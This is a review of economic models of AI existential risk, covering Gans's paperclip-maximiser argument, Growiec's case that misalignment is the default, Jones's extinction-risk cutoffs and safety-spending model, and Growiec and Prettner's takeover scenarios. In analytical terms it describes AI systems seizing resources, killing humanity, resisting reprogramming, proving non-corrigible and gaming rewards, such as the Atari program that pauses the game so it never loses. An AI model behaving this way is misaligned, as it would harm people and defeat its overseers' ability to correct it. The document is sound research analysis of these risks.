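*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) gives a different reason for restraint. It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Gans places this AI in a "jungle economy", where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts at the bottom with no resources, but it can use what it acquires to become stronger. Suppose there are 100 levels of strength, the people at each level own 10 units of resources, and each step up takes 6 units. The AI gains a net 4 units at every step, so it climbs to the top and leaves people with nothing. If each step took 12 units, the AI would use more resources climbing than it gained.

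Gans then assumes instead that the AI cannot improve itself directly and must build specialised AIs to do so. A helper designed to accumulate power would soon be stronger than its maker and would take its maker's resources too, so the paperclip AI would face the same control problem that humans face with AI. A superintelligence would foresee this and never switch such a helper on, because some paperclips are better than none. It would still build research assistants, which have no power to seize anything. It would then have to obtain its resources by voluntary trade, which would leave people no worse off. Gans published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2026.

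Even if an AI were better than humans at writing goals for its helpers, Gans argues, a helper told to gather power, hand over the proceeds and shut down could never be sure it had finished, and would keep going to make sure. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goal. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, his summary for a wider audience, he accepts that the apocalypse could happen if AIs "can ‘just do it’" or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. An AI may be able to avoid the control problem by copying itself. Gans's problem arises only when an AI and its helper have different goals, and an exact copy has the same goal as the original.

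A paperclip maximiser also would not need to be certain that a helper would obey before building it. Suppose it can either safely make 1,000 paperclips or build a helper that will deliver a million if it obeys and leave none if it rebels. An AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips will build the helper if the chance of obedience is above 1 in 1,000. In Gans's model, the AI refuses because rebellion is certain, but humans have gone on building AI despite facing the same control problem.

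Gans offered another reason for optimism after a conference on the economics of transformative AI, where he met people who feared that a superintelligence would kill humanity in self-defence. He observed that society values AI too much to slow it down. If so, people have no reason to threaten it, and it has no reason to kill them. He is more worried about malicious people using AI before superintelligence arrives. He also doubts some safeguards. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) concludes that such governance cannot. His argument about self-defence may well be right, but the AI in the blogger's model kills because people own things it can use rather than because it feels threatened, and its value to them does not remove that motive.

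### Bottlenecks

An AI that wanted to seize control would still have to acquire the means, and many economists doubt it could do so quickly. As in the earlier nursing example, the limit may be whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase Goldfarb quotes. If a project has 100 steps of one day each and AI completes 95 of them instantly, the project still takes five days, and improving the AI at those 95 steps would not shorten it further. A superintelligence that designed a weapon or a robot factory in an afternoon might still have to wait for materials, construction and electricity.

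In Sana Labs' interview *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen named coding as the obvious part of the economy without such bottlenecks and said there were not many others. For comparison, he recalled that better software and inventory management in the late 1990s raised US productivity by about half a percentage point. He thinks AI is much better than the technology of that time, but that it is now held back by how slowly people adopt it rather than by its quality.

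If bottlenecks were disappearing, economic data should show it, for example through faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of machines. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus tested for an approaching "singularity", a point beyond which growth accelerates dramatically. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, cites the paper as showing no signs that one was near.

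That finding predates ChatGPT, and Growiec explains why earlier data may be a poor guide. The world's capacity to store, process and transmit data doubles every two or three years, while global output takes 20 to 30 years to double. Output has not kept pace with computing because people still had to do some essential tasks, which made them the bottleneck. Transformative AI would do those tasks as well. In the 100-step project, automating the 96th step cuts the delay from five days to four, but automating the last step eliminates it. Growth could therefore look ordinary until shortly before it accelerates. Growiec reports one estimate that AI would need only three to five years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He also mentions two studies that extrapolated the world economy's long-run growth, one putting a singularity at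 around 2047 and the other at around 2052.

Bottlenecks are better evidence against a sudden economic takeover than against a sudden catastrophe. Rebuilding industry around machines requires progress in almost every sector, but releasing an engineered virus does not. An AI that still needed human workers to maintain its power supply would have good reason not to kill them, but that dependence might not deter a person who used AI to make such a weapon.

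### Unaligned goals as the default

Each of these arguments is about what could restrain an AI with bad intentions. Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, argues that bad outcomes are the default and that such restraints are unlikely to hold. He splits the risk into the probability that somebody builds transformative AI and the probability that its goals do not match human flourishing. He thinks the first may be close to one if policy does not change.

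For the second, he relies on two ideas from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, acquire resources, use them efficiently and become more capable. A sufficiently intelligent system would also resist attempts to reprogram it, so its designers would have to get its goals right the first time.

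Growiec gives examples of AI systems that did not do what their designers intended. One program learned to pause an Atari game indefinitely so that it could never lose. Others that designed robots in a virtual world exploited errors in its simulated physics. Designers can reward the wrong thing, or reward the right thing and still produce a system that has learned to pursue a different goal. Growiec sees a similar failure in evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced humans, who pursue their own aims and change the world far faster than natural selection can respond. More computing power fixes many gaps in what AI can do, but Growiec does not expect it to fix these failures. He also warns that competition may lead a laboratory to release a system before anyone has fixed them.

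The economic part of the case rests on Growiec's account of bottlenecks. As long as people do something essential, an AI would damage its own interests by harming them. Once machines can do everything, Growiec writes, an AI's decision about whether to "terminate our species" depends only on whether human existence helps it reach its goal. Thompson would largely accept that description of a misaligned AI's incentives, but expects people to remain useful. In the zinc example, the two economists disagree about whether a plot of land will eventually produce more with a person on it or with machines.

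Growiec thinks that even small differences between an AI's goals and human interests could be fatal, and that alignment must be perfect. Critics can question this. In the exchange economy described earlier, an AI that lost more than 5 units of utility by killing everyone would choose to trade. An AI would also gain proportionally less from killing humanity as it grew richer. If it already owned 999 of every 1,000 units of resources, killing humanity would add only 0.1 per cent to its wealth, and even a slight concern for people might be enough to spare them. That concern would have to be for people's actual lives, and not for some measurable stand-in such as expressions of approval. The Atari program shows that a system can learn the stand-in instead, but not how often this would happen in a superintelligence. That probability has to come from research on AI, because economic models don't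 determine it.

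## How much extinction risk would faster growth be worth?

Economists can work out how high the probability of extinction would have to be before AI was no longer worth the risk. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) does this for an AI that could raise living standards by more than electricity did and could also kill everyone. Jones suspects that an AI capable of transforming the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. If so, nobody can have the growth without accepting some of the risk.

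### Choosing when to switch AI off

Suppose a social planner can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and the hazard rate is δ. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Either humanity dies immediately, or it survives and consumes c = c₀e^(gT) per person for ever, where c₀ is today's consumption. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

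EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The planner picks the T that makes this as large as possible. One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs each person δu(c). It also raises consumption by gc. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to utility, so the benefit is gcu′(c). The planner keeps the AI running while the benefit exceeds the cost, and stops when

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

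N and ρ drop out because they multiply the gains and the losses equally.

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the average American today it is about 6. The right side is the ratio of growth to hazard. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent hazard, the ratio is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. This point arrives eventually because, as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

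How soon v(c) reaches 10 depends on γ, the risk-aversion coefficient. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v(c) = 6 + log c when today's consumption is 1. Log c must therefore rise by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. US income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 per cent a year, 55-fold growth takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the planner accepts a 33 per cent risk of human extinction.

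With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent above today's level. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4 per cent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner runs it for 2.4 years and accepts a 2 per cent risk.

At a hazard of 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of γ. A planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years at a hazard of 1 per cent, for about 7 years at 1.5 per cent, and not at all above 1.67 per cent.

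This planner can also accept more total risk when the AI is safer. If the risk of extinction is 0.5 per cent each year, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 per cent chance of extinction overall. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 per cent, whatever the annual risk and the growth rate. That limit is more informative than the results for particular annual risks, because Jones made up those risks.

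In this model, the economy stops growing once the AI is turned off. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, instead lets consumption grow at 2 per cent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With γ just above 1 and a hazard of 1 per cent, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15. The planner has less reason to gamble on AI to make people rich when ordinary growth will eventually make them just as rich.

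### One gamble, taken once

In Jones's second model, the planner simply chooses between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time probability δ of killing everyone at once (δ was previously a yearly rate). If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever.

The population gains new members at birth rate b and loses them at mortality rate m. Total welfare adds up everyone's utility over time, and the weight on each future year shrinks at the rate r = ρ − b + m. For γ = 2, with today's population and consumption both set to 1, the sum works out as

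U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone always had the maximum utility of 7. The second is the shortfall from limited consumption, and faster growth makes it smaller.

Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The existential-risk cutoff, the highest one-time risk that the planner would accept, is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

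Jones sets ρ − b at 1 per cent and mortality at 1 per cent a year, so r is 2 per cent. Growth is 2 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it. Then:

- Without AI, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.
- The cutoff is δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 per cent.

If AI makes growth five times as fast for ever, total welfare rises by only 5 per cent. Even a singularity that delivered infinite consumption tomorrow would only remove the shortfall, raising U to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 per cent. A society growing at 2 per cent a year already gets 325 of those 350 units, or 93 per cent of the welfare that unlimited wealth could provide. In a 2024 SIEPR interview, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that growth of 10 per cent a year "would be just as good as a singularity".

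The table gives his cutoffs for different values of γ.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so the prospect of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points to a large economic literature that focuses on values above 1. The British government uses a value of exactly 1, which is reasonable for comparing road schemes, but a planner who applied it here would accept near-certain extinction for a small chance of infinite consumption.

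### Longer lives

The last two columns of the table assume that AI also cures diseases and cuts mortality from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, r falls to 1.5 per cent and U becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, so the cutoff rises from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent.

Nearly all of this increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 per cent, the cutoff would still be 26 per cent. Jones describes mortality and extinction as being "in the same units". Extra consumption only raises each year's utility towards a ceiling of 7, while an extra year of life adds nearly 7.

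The result doesn't depend on giving weight to people not yet born. If b is zero and ρ is 1 per cent, the formula covers only people alive today and gives the same 29 per cent. Someone who cared only about their own future would also reach this answer, provided they thought AI would double their life expectancy.

Jones also gives the distant future more weight by lowering ρ − b to −0.45 per cent, which makes r 0.55 per cent without AI. If AI brings infinite consumption but no reduction in mortality, the cutoff for γ = 2 then drops from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent. It drops because extinction would forfeit a longer future, and ordinary growth would bring most of that future close to the ceiling on utility anyway. The cutoff approaches zero as r does.

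If AI also halves mortality, however, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 per cent. With AI, r is 0.05 per cent, an eleventh of its value without AI, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much. Part of the rise comes from holding the birth rate constant, because fewer deaths then make the population grow faster for ever. Jones therefore tries a version with a constant number of births each year and a planner who does not discount at all. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 per cent.

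Larger populations have a similar effect in the simple model. Houlden shows that population growth caused by AI offsets the hazard one for one. If AI carries a hazard of 1 per cent a year and makes the population grow by 0.4 per cent a year, the planner treats the hazard as 0.6 per cent. People with a person-affecting view would object that creating new people does not compensate those whom AI might kill.

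Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) avoids that objection by counting only people who already exist, and still reaches more extreme conclusions than Jones. He argues that developing superintelligence resembles "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone alive today will die anyway, so a chance of a much longer life may be worth a large risk of dying sooner. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, his simplest case assumes that AI would lower everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise expected lifespan even at a 97 per cent risk of extinction. For somebody with forty years left, a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than they would otherwise have.

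That calculation gives a year of life in the thirty-fifth century the same weight as next year. If the same person discounts future welfare at 1 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk falls to 67 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year it falls to 14 per cent. Bostrom reports that high risks are often still worth taking in versions of the calculation that include discounting and let additional years lose value. Critics can accept his arithmetic and still reject the conclusion if they doubt that AI would bring such long lives, or if they think extinction destroys more than the remaining years of people now alive.

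### Who would take the bet

People with lower incomes would accept more risk. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is their consumption relative to the US average. That is 2.5 years for someone who consumes half the average, or $20,000 a year, and 13 years for someone who consumes twice the average. If AI brought 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent hazard, the poorer person would run it for about 11 years and accept an 11 per cent risk of extinction. The richer person would never switch it on.

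According to SIEPR's interview, poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to people who have little. The entrepreneurs who build AI may also tolerate far more risk than the average person, so they may take gambles that most people would refuse.

The formula becomes unreliable for the very poor. Below about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average US consumption, 7 − 1/c is negative, which implies that being alive is worse than being dead. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to keep living. Poverty plausibly makes people more willing to take risks for growth, but we cannot use this utility function to estimate how much risk the poorest would accept.

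Growth also has to reach poor people for them to gain from it, and Jones assumes that everyone's consumption rises together. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, ordinary households cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies, so they may lose income to AI without sharing in its profits. Such a household may want to veto AI even when AI is efficient in the Kaldor-Hicks sense, meaning that the owners gain enough to compensate everyone else, whether or not they do.

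Suppose AI raises national output tenfold but cuts one household's consumption by a fifth. With γ = 2, that household's utility drops from 6 to 5.75, and it would refuse AI even if the risk of extinction were zero. In *Hedging the Singularity*, a household that can freely buy claims on AI capital no longer wants to veto AI. Some opposition to AI may therefore be more about who owns it than how dangerous it is, and wider ownership could make people more willing to accept the danger.

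### Testing the assumptions

The second model does not require an invented yearly hazard, but the planner still has to estimate the one-time risk and compare it with the cutoff. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, a planner who puts that risk at 2 per cent should adopt AI, and one who puts it at 10 per cent should refuse, even if they agree on every economic parameter. If AI would also halve mortality, both should adopt it.

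Jones also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. In his models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10 per cent chance of dying in both cases. A society can recover from losing a tenth of its people but not from extinction, and Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases as very different.

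An evolutionary argument supports that intuition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites research by Robson and Samuelson, who found that natural selection should favour greater aversion to risks that hit everyone at once than to equal risks that strike individuals separately. Having children partly insures a person against their own death, but not if the children die in the same disaster.

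If a planner regards extinction as k times as bad as the individual deaths alone, the cutoff falls by a factor of k. At k = 10, the cutoff for 10 per cent growth and γ = 2 falls from 4.9 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the cutoff with longer lives falls from 29 per cent to 2.9 per cent. Economics cannot determine k, and someone who thinks all future generations matter might choose a value far above 10.

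Longer lives increase the cutoff more than anything else in the model, and Jones assumes that AI will provide them, citing what it has already done for protein folding, drug discovery and medical imaging. But the decision depends on how much longer people would live with the dangerous AI than without it. If safer research could cut mortality to 0.75 per cent a year without any risk of extinction, the cutoff would be 18 per cent instead of 29. If it could achieve the full reduction to 0.5 per cent, the cutoff would be 4.3 per cent, slightly lower than if AI had no medical benefits at all. Jones's examples came from fairly narrow systems, so they are weak evidence that people must accept an existential risk to get the cures.

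Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. His models leave out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. They also leave out spending on safety, which is the subject of his later paper.

### Several futures instead of two

Jones's planner finds out immediately whether AI will kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner think the danger could also appear decades later, and they divide the future into five possible outcomes. These depend on four probabilities:

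- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the probability that an AI that has taken over has goals incompatible with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at first is not corrigible. A corrigible AI corrects its goals when they turn out to be flawed, and keeps them sound as it improves itself.

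The table shows how these combine. The last column sets all four probabilities to one half, which Growiec and Prettner call being "radically agnostic".

| Outcome | Probability | If each p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p₁ | 50% |
| Transformative AI under human control | p₁(1 − p₂) | 25% |
| Lasting abundance under a friendly AI | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 6% |
| Immediate extinction | p₁p₂p₃ | 12.5% |
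| Delayed extinction | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 6% |

Adding the probabilities of the two kinds of extinction gives p(doom), which here is 19 per cent. Similar values of p(doom) can come with very different chances of lasting abundance. If transformative AI is certain, a takeover has a probability of 0.8, and p₃ and p₄ are both 0.1, then p(doom) is 15 per cent, but the chance of lasting abundance is 65 per cent instead of 6. A planner therefore can't tell from p(doom) alone whether the gamble is worthwhile.

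Growiec and Prettner describe five ways an AI takeover could go wrong. The AI might not care about people. Its idea of human welfare might be too narrow and leave out something essential, such as fresh water or oxygen. That idea might instead be too broad and include something lethal, such as bacteria that are useful for producing energy but deadly to humans. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up until they kill people or permanently incapacitate them. Finally, the AI might stop working after people had come to depend on machines they could not understand or repair.

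A friendly takeover could also leave many people badly off, because there is more than one way to define the common good. An AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population of people whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare, it might keep the population small by restricting births or even killing people. If it maximised the welfare of the worst-off person, it would redistribute until everyone had the same amount.

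### Why growth might require a takeover

The planner in this model risks a takeover because Growiec and Prettner believe that growth cannot accelerate dramatically without one. They divide production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the information needed to direct them. Leaving out human physical labour, output is

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

K is the stock of machines and computers, and N is the number of people. In the second part of the formula, hN is human thinking and ψχK is thinking by computers. A is the level of technology, and α scales the machines' physical work. Hardware and software depend on each other.

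When computers can do all the necessary thinking, human thinking becomes a negligible part of the total. Doubling capital (K) then doubles hardware and software, and therefore output. The economy can grow as fast as people or machines can build more computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put that rate at 20 to 30 per cent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing. If some of the thinking still requires people, growth is limited by how quickly they become more productive. In their calculations, growth without a takeover stays at 1.75 per cent.

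On this argument, the tasks people would have to give up include management, politics and military command, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the rest of the economy and competitors who automated those decisions would win. This is the most debatable step, because people might keep control over a few important choices, such as what an AI may do with weapons or whether it can alter its own goals, while machines handled ordinary management. If that arrangement allowed growth of even 10 per cent a year, a planner with bounded utility would have very little to gain by giving up those choices too.

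### When the planner would refuse

Growiec and Prettner calculate total welfare in each future, much as Jones does, and look for the risk at which a planner is indifferent between developing transformative AI and going without it. Their baseline combines a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, with a moderate discount rate of 3 per cent and the optimistic assumption that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, the planner should refuse transformative AI in any of the following cases:

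- The chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28 per cent.
- Extinction is certain to happen within 196 years of the takeover.
- The chance of immediate extinction is 0.003 per cent, and there is also a chance above 1.2 per cent that the AI proves non-corrigible and kills everyone after 50 years.
- The yearly hazard rises as people grow richer and levels off above roughly 0.009 per cent, which is less than 1 per cent a century.

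If the risk of extinction keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, growth itself makes extinction more likely, and the planner rejects faster growth unless wealth has almost no effect on that risk. In a simplified version of the model where consumption starts at subsistence, quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected lifespan.

The 196-year result, in which extinction is certain, follows from the discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 per cent of the future's total weight, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28 per cent chance of losing everything now. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the planner would require at least 613 years before extinction. A planner who did not discount would always choose a future that doesn't end over one that does.

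Patience has a less predictable effect when the danger is immediate. With logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable risk from 45 per cent to 88 per cent, because the benefits of growth accumulate indefinitely. With γ at 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Growiec and Prettner state that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but in their figures this holds reliably only when utility is unbounded.

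### Why the two sets of cutoffs differ

A cutoff of 0.28 per cent is far below anything in Jones's table. The difference comes mostly from the value that each model places on staying alive. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive. Utility is zero at subsistence and also zero after death. Unlike Jones's function, this one has no separate constant ū that can be adjusted until the value of life matches what people actually pay for safety. The value of life depends entirely on how far above subsistence people are.

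Their published cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times subsistence. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, whereas Jones derives $250,000 from the value of a statistical life. The table shows how the cutoff for immediate extinction changes if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's models, with everything else unchanged.

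| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Published cutoff | Cutoff if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The same change shortens the 196 years to about 63. Growiec and Prettner say their results are robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. They vary growth, discounting and risk aversion but hold the starting level of consumption fixed, and when γ is above 1, the answer depends largely on that level.

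The conclusion that transformative AI should be almost completely safe could still be right for a different reason. A planner who starts from Jones's value of life would arrive at 0.28 per cent by treating extinction as about 57 times as bad as the individual deaths alone. Anyone who believes that humanity could have a very long future, and that the people in it matter, might think 57 is too low. The argument would then rest explicitly on the moral importance of future generations rather than on how much present people would pay to protect their own lives.

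Growiec and Prettner also respond to Jones's point about longer lives. They accept that AI might protect humanity from other causes of extinction, for instance by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, and that this would favour the gamble. But AI might equally well design pathogens or make nuclear war more likely. They argue that natural dangers alone would probably leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, whereas an AI that isn't guaranteed to behave well could reduce this to decades. This is a good argument against building AI as protection against asteroids, but it doesn't answer Jones, whose example concerns ordinary deaths from illness and old age, which kill about 1 per cent of people every year in his model.

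Another problem with both models is that they use the same γ to describe how people feel about spreading their consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner see no obvious reason these should match, and suggest that future work use preferences that separate them. They also doubt that the average person's γ will decide the matter, because a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice. Judging by their careers and public appearances, these people are unusually comfortable with risk.

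## How much should society spend on reducing the risk?

The last section covered models of whether to accept a dangerous technology at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much income society should give up to make it safer. He first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic gave him a way to approach it.

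Covid carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans limited their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP, or about $3,400 per person at a GDP per head of $85,000. With a statistical life valued at $10 million, that sacrifice was worthwhile if it lowered the average person's risk of dying by about 0.03 percentage points. Jones argues that a similar sacrifice might make sense for AI, since many experts think it is at least as dangerous as Covid was.

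He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. Nobody chose 4 per cent as a budget, and he sees little reason to think it was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 per cent of them. The comparison also relates the cost to the size of the danger but leaves out how much the spending reduced it, an omission Parson criticized in Posner's work.

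### Three factors

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of T years. At the end of it, either everyone dies or life continues. They should keep adding to the safety budget until the utility they lose by giving up one more dollar equals the fall in the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of the life they have left. Jones rearranges that condition into

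s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and δ is the probability of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

Jones starts with figures he considers low. He sets η at 0.01, which means doubling the safety budget would cut a 1 per cent risk only to about 0.993 per cent. With δ at 1 per cent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income on safety.

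### From 1.8 per cent to 15.8 per cent

η and δ both change as spending rises, so Jones replaces them with a curve. Written in terms of the yearly share s, it is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The exponent sT is total spending measured in years of GDP, and each year of GDP spent removes a fraction ξ of the remaining removable risk.

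In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625 per cent, and no amount of spending can bring it below 0.5 per cent. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting at 1 per cent a year, that is about 120 years of consumption.

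With these numbers, optimal spending on safety in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
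| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each future life at twice that of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as many years left to live.

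Spending nothing can also be right. The first dollar does the most good in this model, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is. Jones shows that this happens when, roughly,

ξ × T × W < 1

W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. In the baseline, it is 1 per cent × ½ × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. The left side is then ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money were only a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

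### Counting every year of spending

The T in that condition is a mistake, because Jones multiplies the benefit by the number of years of spending but counts the cost only once. Spending one year's GDP removes half of a risk that people would pay 0.6 of a year's income to eliminate, so the benefit is worth 0.3 of a year's income. Spending at the same rate for ten years has up to ten times the benefit but also costs ten times as much.

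A simpler check gives the same result. Jones told an audience in August 2025 that, in his baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. That would cost about $85,000 per American. At $7.5 million per life, the quarter-point cut is worth $18,750 per person.

If we count the cost in all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending returns about 42 cents in the baseline, so the best budget is zero. The rough calculation in Jones's abstract already spreads the cost over time. It divides the $100,000 that people would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk over two decades, which gives about 5 per cent of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and in his baseline no amount of money can do that. The 1.8 per cent figure is a share of one year's income, and comes to 0.18 per cent a year if spread over ten.

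The model can still justify large budgets if the risk is higher. With a ten-year horizon, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each of Jones's recommended budgets applies to a risk ten times as high as he stated. The best budget is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year for a risk of 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, and 15.8 per cent for a risk of 10 per cent. If the risk is below about 2.4 per cent, the best budget is zero unless spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes.

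Early spending may well be more effective than Jones's curve implies. He sets the curve's shape by guessing what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, and that guess is weak evidence of what the first few billion dollars would achieve, since they could pay for the most promising research. The next table, which doesn't use the curve, shows how much each budget would have to reduce the probability of extinction to be worth its cost to the 340 million people in the United States, if each life is valued at $7.5 million.

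| Spending each year for ten years | Share of US GDP | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.003% | 1 in 250,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 1 in 2,500 |
| $310 billion | 1% | 1 in 820 |
| $4.9 trillion | 15.8% | 1 in 52 |

The last budget would have to remove almost 2 percentage points of risk, which is more than the entire baseline risk of 1 per cent. The $100 billion budget, which Jones described in August as straightforward to justify, would have to remove only 0.04 percentage points. That is plausible if the risk is 1 per cent and researchers can use the money well.

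### When nobody knows the parameters

Jones doesn't claim to know the right values, so he also ran 10 million simulations. In each, he drew the initial risk at random between 0 and 2 per cent, the fraction of it that could be removed between 0 and 1, and the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP between 0 and 0.99. The value of a life varied between $5 million and $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives varied between 5 and 20 years. He then calculated the best budget for each draw.

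The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When he included one future generation, the average rose to 18.4 per cent, and when he instead let the initial risk go as high as 10 per cent, it rose to 20.7 per cent. These figures come from a draft of March 2025. The August slides repeat them, and in January 2026 Gilson again reported an average slightly above 8 per cent, with zero in about a third of cases. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the conclusion that at least 1 per cent is justified in most cases.

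That conclusion depends on counting the cost only once. With every year of spending included, the best budget would be zero in more than four-fifths of the runs. If risks range up to 10 per cent, it would be zero in about half.

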